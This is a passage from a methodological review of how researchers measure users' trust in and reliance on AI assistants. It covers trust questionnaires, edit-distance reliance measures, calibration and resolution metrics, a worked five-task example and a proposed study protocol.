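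Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust with Hoffman's scale for explainable AI, leaving out its item on wariness. They measured reliance with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one, adjusted for length. Participants trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but how much of the text they changed did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that people kept relying on the text to avoid a mentally demanding task. Participants found the extra information useful but the interface cluttered. The instructions suggested finishing each task in about 20 minutes.

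A sample of 26 is enough to show that trust fell, but not that reliance stayed the same. When each person tries both interfaces, a difference has to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant with 26 people. If trust fell by 0.5 standard deviations and reliance by 0.3, only the drop in trust would be significant, which is the pattern the study found, yet the two effects would be too similar to tell apart. The true effect on reliance would have to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

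Edit distance also misses careful checking that leads to few changes, so PaperTrail could have made people much more careful without increasing their edit distance. The effort explanation is plausible, but the study would support it better if the researchers had counted the errors left in the edited texts.

### Weak measurement and small differences between people

Trust scores can correlate weakly with reliance even when trust strongly affects it, because a few decisions are a poor measure of how readily someone follows an assistant. Suppose people follow an assistant 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, and this tendency has a true correlation of 0.5 with trust. Stable differences between people then account for 0.15² / (0.75 × 0.25), or 0.12, of the variance in a single yes-or-no decision. For the average of *k* decisions, the share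 is 0.12*k* / (1 + 0.12(*k* − 1)). If the trust scores contain no error, a study would find a correlation of 0.5 times the square root of that share.

| Decisions per person | Share from stable differences | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

A study with one decision per person could therefore find a correlation almost as low as Patton's average even if the true correlation were 0.5. But weak measurement could fully explain why the average is so low only if the reviewed studies typically measured reliance about as badly as a single decision does. With ten decisions per person, correcting for weak measurement would raise a correlation of 0.15 only to about 0.20.

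Correlations are also lower when everyone in a study uses the same system, because their trust varies less. In the video study by Scharowski and colleagues, the standard deviation of trust scores was about 1.26 for a single chatbot video, compared with 1.80 for the good and bad chatbots combined. The standard correction for this difference would raise a correlation of 0.15 to about 0.21, so the reduced variation doesn't explain much of the weak correlation either.

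Behaviour can also vary too little for a questionnaire to predict. In Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, about nine in ten people followed the assistant whatever its track record, so there were few refusals to predict. Personality seems to explain little about who gives in. Across the team's first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion switched only 3.9 percentage points more often.

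Neither problem explains why group averages for trust and reliance diverge. Random errors in measuring individuals largely cancel out in an average, so they can't easily explain why raw data raised trust but lowered reliance among Short's students. A real gap between attitude and behaviour explains such results better, but it leaves open what else determines behaviour.

### Self-confidence, effort and persuasion

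Self-confidence is the best-supported explanation. People judge whether the assistant is more likely to be right than they are, but a trust questionnaire measures only their view of the assistant. Suppose Rosa expects an assistant to be right 60% of the time on a two-choice question and has no idea of the answer herself. Sam expects it to be right 80% of the time but is 90% sure of his own answer. Rosa should follow the assistant and Sam shouldn't, although Sam trusts it more. In a study of many people like them, trust and reliance would be negatively correlated even though everyone acted reasonably.

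Patton's own experiments fit this account. In simulated warehouse management and in a task of detecting hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer. In Experiment 3, every extra 10 percentage points of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about a quarter. Participants who rated themselves more expert in the subject were not harder to persuade. Researchers therefore need to ask about confidence in the particular answer rather than rely on general expertise.

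Even participants with no idea of the answer had a good reason to reject the always-wrong assistant's advice. It had been wrong four times out of four, so on a two-choice question they could choose the opposite of what it recommended. Low confidence in their own answers therefore didn't by itself justify following it.

Persuasion probably explains part of this. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a short message with the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation. When they got feedback, 6% of them followed the always-wrong assistant, compared with 21% of those who talked to it. A user may distrust an assistant and still find its argument convincing, especially if she can't see what is wrong with it. A question about trust in the assistant doesn't measure how convincing a particular answer is. This problem is more serious for chatbots than for the alarms and autopilots in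 older research, which rarely give arguments.

Effort may well matter most in everyday work, where checking takes time and the user wants to finish. The evidence for effort's role is weaker, because PaperTrail inferred it from the results and participants' comments instead of varying how much effort checking took. An experiment could make checking quicker for half of the participants and test whether they rely less on wrong answers while their trust stays the same.

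### What trust scores add

The case for trust scores is stronger when the aim is to find out what people have noticed. Scores clearly separate good systems from bad ones, and people can sometimes estimate errors quite accurately. Short's students put the error rate of the 70% accurate forecast at about 32%, close to the true 30%. They overestimated the error rate of the 90% accurate forecast, at 16% to 18%, but still knew that it was lower. (These averages leave out people who gave error rates above 80%.)

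That makes scores useful for deciding how to help people who accept too many wrong answers. Those who score high on trust may not know how often the assistant is wrong, so feedback on its errors could help. For people whose trust is already low, more warnings are unlikely to change much, and it would be better to try quicker ways of checking answers.

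## Designing a study that can detect miscalibration

A questionnaire score alone can't show whether people trust an assistant too much, because the score doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Researchers need to know this to decide which kind of help people need. One user may give an assistant a 5 out of 7 and expect it to be right 70% of the time, while another gives it a 5 and expects 95%. If its actual accuracy is 80%, the first user underestimates it and the second overestimates it, even though their scores are identical.

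Asking about errors doesn't help if people answer on a similar scale. In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, participants rated how often the assistant had said something incorrect, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 3.0 for the assistant with a perfect track record, 4.6 for the half-right one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. Over all five conversations, the true error rates were about 10%, 50% and 90%. If the seven points are spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, the ratings correspond to 33%, 60% and 77%, which would suggest that people overestimated the best assistant's error rate and underestimated the worst one's. But people who avoid the ends of a scale could give the same ratings even if they had judged all three assistants correctly.

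Verbal categories have the same problem. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 34% of people said they had "sometimes" come across inaccurate information from chatbots in the previous 30 days, and 27% said "rarely". One person may answer "sometimes" after noticing ten errors in a thousand answers, and another may answer "rarely" after noticing two in ten.

Scores can still show whether trust differs between tasks or changes when accuracy changes, provided the items work the same way each time. But no one can tell from a one-point fall whether trust has fallen far enough.

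### What earlier studies compared trust with

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust, 16 of which used the Jian scale. It describes the same problem with units, which the studies dealt with in three ways.

| Approach | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare average trust in more and less accurate systems | Different groups use an aid that is right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time | People may trust all of the systems too much |
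| Correlate trust with accuracy | The same people rate an aid as its accuracy changes | Trust may change too much or too little |
| Compare reliance with the ideal | People delegate images to an aid, and the researchers know the best number to delegate | People may delegate to save effort, not because they trust the aid |

Comparing averages was the most common approach. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against it and consider correlations better, but a correlation can be just as misleading. For Ana, the invented user whose trust fell by only 3 points while accuracy fell by 45, the correlation between trust and accuracy is 0.97. A correlation measures how consistently trust rises with accuracy, not by how much. The slope, the change in trust for each point of accuracy, would reveal her poor resolution, but it has a clear target value only if trust and accuracy are in the same unit.

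In Mehrotra and colleagues' review, nearly 40% of the papers measured appropriate trust with self-reports, about 26% with behaviour and nearly 20% with both. The review also distinguishes relative benchmarks, such as whether a system is getting better or worse, from absolute ones, such as whether it is right. If people barely trust a nearly perfect system and trust a perfect one slightly more, their trust moves in the right direction but is still far too low.

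Two recent projects put trust and capability on a common numerical scale. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, each from 0 to 1, and subtracts one from the other. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the chatbot classifies the user as trusting it too much or too little. They tried it in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law.

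The estimates for the chatbot and the user have the same range but not the same unit. The chatbot's trustworthiness estimate starts from a general benchmark and changes when an observer enters a judgement about the interaction, so 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are right. About 85% of the weight in the estimate for the user comes from whether they accept answers and 15% from their ratings, so it mostly measures reliance. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should compare the evidence rather than two numbers derived from it.

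*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to an automated agent. Depending on the version, the agent sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and participants report how much they trust the agent and themselves. Each person works with all three versions, so researchers can see how their trust changes. But the best share to hand over depends on how many pieces the person can sort alone, so someone who hands half of the pieces to an agent that manages 50% isn't necessarily relying on it correctly.

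### Asking for expected accuracy

The simplest solution is to ask people to estimate the assistant's accuracy on each task as a percentage: "If the assistant answered 100 more questions like these, how many answers would be completely correct?" The estimate can be compared directly with the assistant's actual accuracy. If a user answers 75 and the accuracy is 60%, the user has overestimated it by 15 points. The question has to define "correct", because one user may accept a summary with a wrong date and another may not.

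*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. But someone may expect an assistant to be right 95% of the time and still not trust it with a medical question. Researchers should therefore collect both accuracy estimates and direct ratings of trust, and report the estimates as expected accuracy rather than as trust.

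People find it hard to judge which individual answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from its output and hidden from participants.

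They used two measures, which correspond roughly to calibration and resolution. For the first, expected calibration error, they grouped similar estimates, took the gap between the average estimate and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The second, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

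With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. Yet in the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of chatbot answers.

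The 29-point error probably doesn't apply to current assistants, because the models tested are old and the questions were unusually hard. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. This gave them plenty of errors to analyse, but a user who expects an assistant to do as well as it does on ordinary questions will overestimate it on a harder set.

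Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so if an assistant writes long summaries and short references, people may judge the summaries more accurate just because they are longer. People's estimates of accuracy improved when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. But their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. A study therefore has to measure both beliefs and decisions, since better-calibrated beliefs don't guarantee better decisions.

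Predicting how well an assistant will do on a task is a different skill from judging an answer it has already given. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites findings that people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance and that such predictions become less reliable as systems become more capable. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people generalise from a model's performance on one question to another. It found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A study that assigns every task can't detect bad choices of this kind, so it is worth asking participants which tasks they would hand over.

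### A protocol

The following steps are for a study of whether users of one assistant adjust their trust and reliance to match its accuracy on different tasks.

1. Choose about five tasks that differ widely in accuracy but have similar stakes and answer lengths. As *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* notes, what people report and what they do can diverge depending on how they interact with a system and how the study presents the risk, so these should also be the same for every task.

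2. Measure accuracy on the same questions and the same model version that participants will use. A published benchmark score isn't a substitute. The easiest way is to generate the answers once, store them, and have two people mark them by rules written in advance. If participants chat with the assistant live, researchers have to save and mark every conversation, because the assistant may change its answer when a user objects. Jones and colleagues dropped six questions from their last experiment because the model had given in to participants on them most often.

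3. Ask for trust and expected accuracy for each task, before and after participants use the assistant. The three-item short form is enough for trust. Participants should also estimate how many of the questions they could answer correctly themselves, since reliance depends on that too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives an example of before-and-after wording, in which "I will be able to" becomes "I was able to". It found that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, so a final rating is hard to interpret without an initial one.

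4. Record reliance instead of asking about it. Where possible, collect an answer from the participant before and after the assistant's answer, and log any checks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI more than they had said they would in all four categories of task. For finding another word for "enjoy", 54% used it, although almost nobody had said they would.

5. Decide in advance who gets feedback. Participants who never learn the correct answers show what people notice by themselves, as in much everyday use. Those who do learn them show whether people can adjust when they have the information. Randomly assigning half of the participants to each condition answers both questions, and the difference is likely to matter, given how strongly feedback affected reliance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

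6. Analyse the results within persons. For each participant, calculate how expected accuracy, trust and reliance change with the assistant's accuracy across tasks, then average these slopes over participants. This requires everyone to do every task, in a random order. About half of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed (49 of 96) used designs in which each person experienced only one condition, so they couldn't have calculated such slopes.

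This protocol shows whether people's beliefs match a real assistant's accuracy, but not whether the accuracy caused those beliefs. Participants might expect more errors in references than in summaries because they have read about invented references, even if they noticed none in the study. To test the cause, researchers can prepare right and wrong answers for every task and randomly decide, for each participant, which tasks get the most errors. If participants then expect more errors on the tasks where they were shown more, the nature of the tasks can't be the explanation. The drawback is that some participants will see an assistant that is bad at summaries and good at references, which may be unlike any they will ever use.

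People's reliance on an AI assistant may depend on what kinds of questions it gets wrong, as well as how many. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people use AI less after they see more errors. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, because easy-task errors make a tool seem less predictable. In an exploratory analysis, task difficulty affected reliance mainly among people who rarely follow AI-related content. Researchers should therefore record how difficult each question is for people and how familiar each participant is with AI.

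### A worked example with five tasks

Suppose Tara, an invented participant, gives these estimates after using an assistant for five tasks:

| Task | Actual accuracy (%) | Expected accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 95 | 85 | −10 |
| Translations | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| Tax questions | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Travel plans | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| References | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Average | 73 | 79 | +6 |

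Her bias, the average difference, is +6 points, which looks tolerable only because her underestimates for summaries and translations cancel some of her overestimates. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is (10 + 5 + 0 + 15 + 30) / 5 = 12 points.

The slope measures her resolution. For each task, researchers take the distance of actual accuracy from its average of 73 and the distance of expected accuracy from its average of 79, and multiply the two. They add up the five products and divide by the sum of the squared distances for actual accuracy:

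slope = (22 × 6 + 17 × 6 + 7 × 1 + 13 × 4 + 33 × 9) / (22² + 17² + 7² + 13² + 33²) = 590 / 2,080 = 0.28

When accuracy falls by 10 points, Tara's expectation falls by only about 3, a slope of about 0.3. With perfect resolution, the slope would be 1. She expects 3 wrong references out of 10 when 6 are wrong. The correlation between her expectations and the assistant's accuracy is 0.99, so it doesn't reveal this problem.

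A participant with sound judgement can still have a low slope if she has seen few answers. Suppose Tara starts with the same expectation for every task and sensibly gives it as much weight as ten observed answers. After she sees four marked answers per task, her slope should be about 4 / (4 + 10), or 0.29, which is close to her actual slope of 0.28. After 40 marked answers per task, it should be about 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.80. If it is still 0.28 by then, she has learned much less than she could have. Researchers should therefore report how many answers participants saw, and ideally ask for estimates at several points.

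Five tasks are also too few to diagnose one person, because the estimated slope is imprecise, but they are enough to describe a group. If each of Tara's estimates has a random error of about 10 points, the standard error of her slope is 10 / √2,080, or 0.22, so her true slope could easily be 0 or 0.6. Across 100 people with the same true slope, the standard error of the average is only 0.02.

### Signs that the study has failed

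The study can't detect resolution if most participants give the top score of 7 for both summaries and tax questions. A pilot with about 20 people should reveal such ceiling effects. Using harder questions or tasks on which the assistant is less accurate would help, as would replacing the seven-point scale with percentages, which leave more room for ratings to differ.

Current assistants will probably make too few errors for a study to measure each participant's overreliance well. If a participant sees 20 independent answers from an assistant that is 95% accurate, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them are wrong. On average, a participant will see only one wrong answer, so most people's measured overreliance will be either 0% or 100%. Adding errors would make overreliance easier to measure, but the accuracy would no longer be 95%. It is better to use more questions or, for tasks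 where the assistant is most accurate, to estimate overreliance for the whole group instead of for each participant.

A model update during a study can hide miscalibration. Suppose the assistant's accuracy on references rises from 40% to 80% halfway through, and every participant expects 60%. The average accuracy is also 60%, so everyone seems perfectly calibrated, although the early participants' expectations were 20 points too high and the later participants' were 20 points too low. Researchers studying a live assistant should therefore repeat the same test questions throughout the study to detect changes in its accuracy. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for Experiment 4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. They also recruited a different group of people and changed how they selected questions, so comparing Experiment 4 with the earlier experiments can't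 isolate the effect of the new model.

Researchers need ground truth to measure the assistant's accuracy. For open-ended tasks, they can analyze only the checkable claims, or they can plant errors. They shouldn't use the model's own confidence as a benchmark. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. If a model is 75% confident about travel plans but right only 60% of the time, a study using that benchmark would treat Tara's estimate of 75% as perfect, even though it is 15 percentage points too high.

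### Reading the three measures together

In the table below, "yes" means that a measure is clearly higher when the same people do tasks on which the assistant is more accurate. Higher reliance means that people adopt more of the assistant's answers or leave more of them unchecked. The conclusions assume that the tasks have similar stakes, that the assistant makes enough errors, and that trust scores can be validly compared across tasks.

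A "yes" in every column doesn't show that people's expectations or reliance are at the right level. To find out whether people expect too much, researchers need to measure the bias in expected accuracy. To find out whether people rely too much, they have to score the decisions against the ground truth and account for the participants' own accuracy.

| Trust score follows accuracy | Expected accuracy follows accuracy | Reliance follows accuracy | What researchers can conclude |
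|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | People distinguish the tasks and act accordingly. |
| Yes | Yes | No | People know where the assistant is weak but don't act on it. Effort or time may be the reason, or the assistant may be better than they are on every task. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Trust and reliance vary together, but not because of expected accuracy. People may also have misunderstood the percentage question. |
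| No | Yes | Yes | People know where the assistant is weak and act on it, but the questionnaire doesn't detect this. |
| Yes | No | No | Trust differs between tasks, probably for reasons other than accuracy. |
| No | Yes | No | People know where the assistant is weak, but neither their trust scores nor their behaviour reflect it. |
| No | No | Yes | People may be spotting errors in individual answers without forming a view of the task, or checking may be easier on the weak tasks. |
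| No | No | No | There is no sign that people have noticed the differences. If they had no feedback, they may have lacked the information to do so. |
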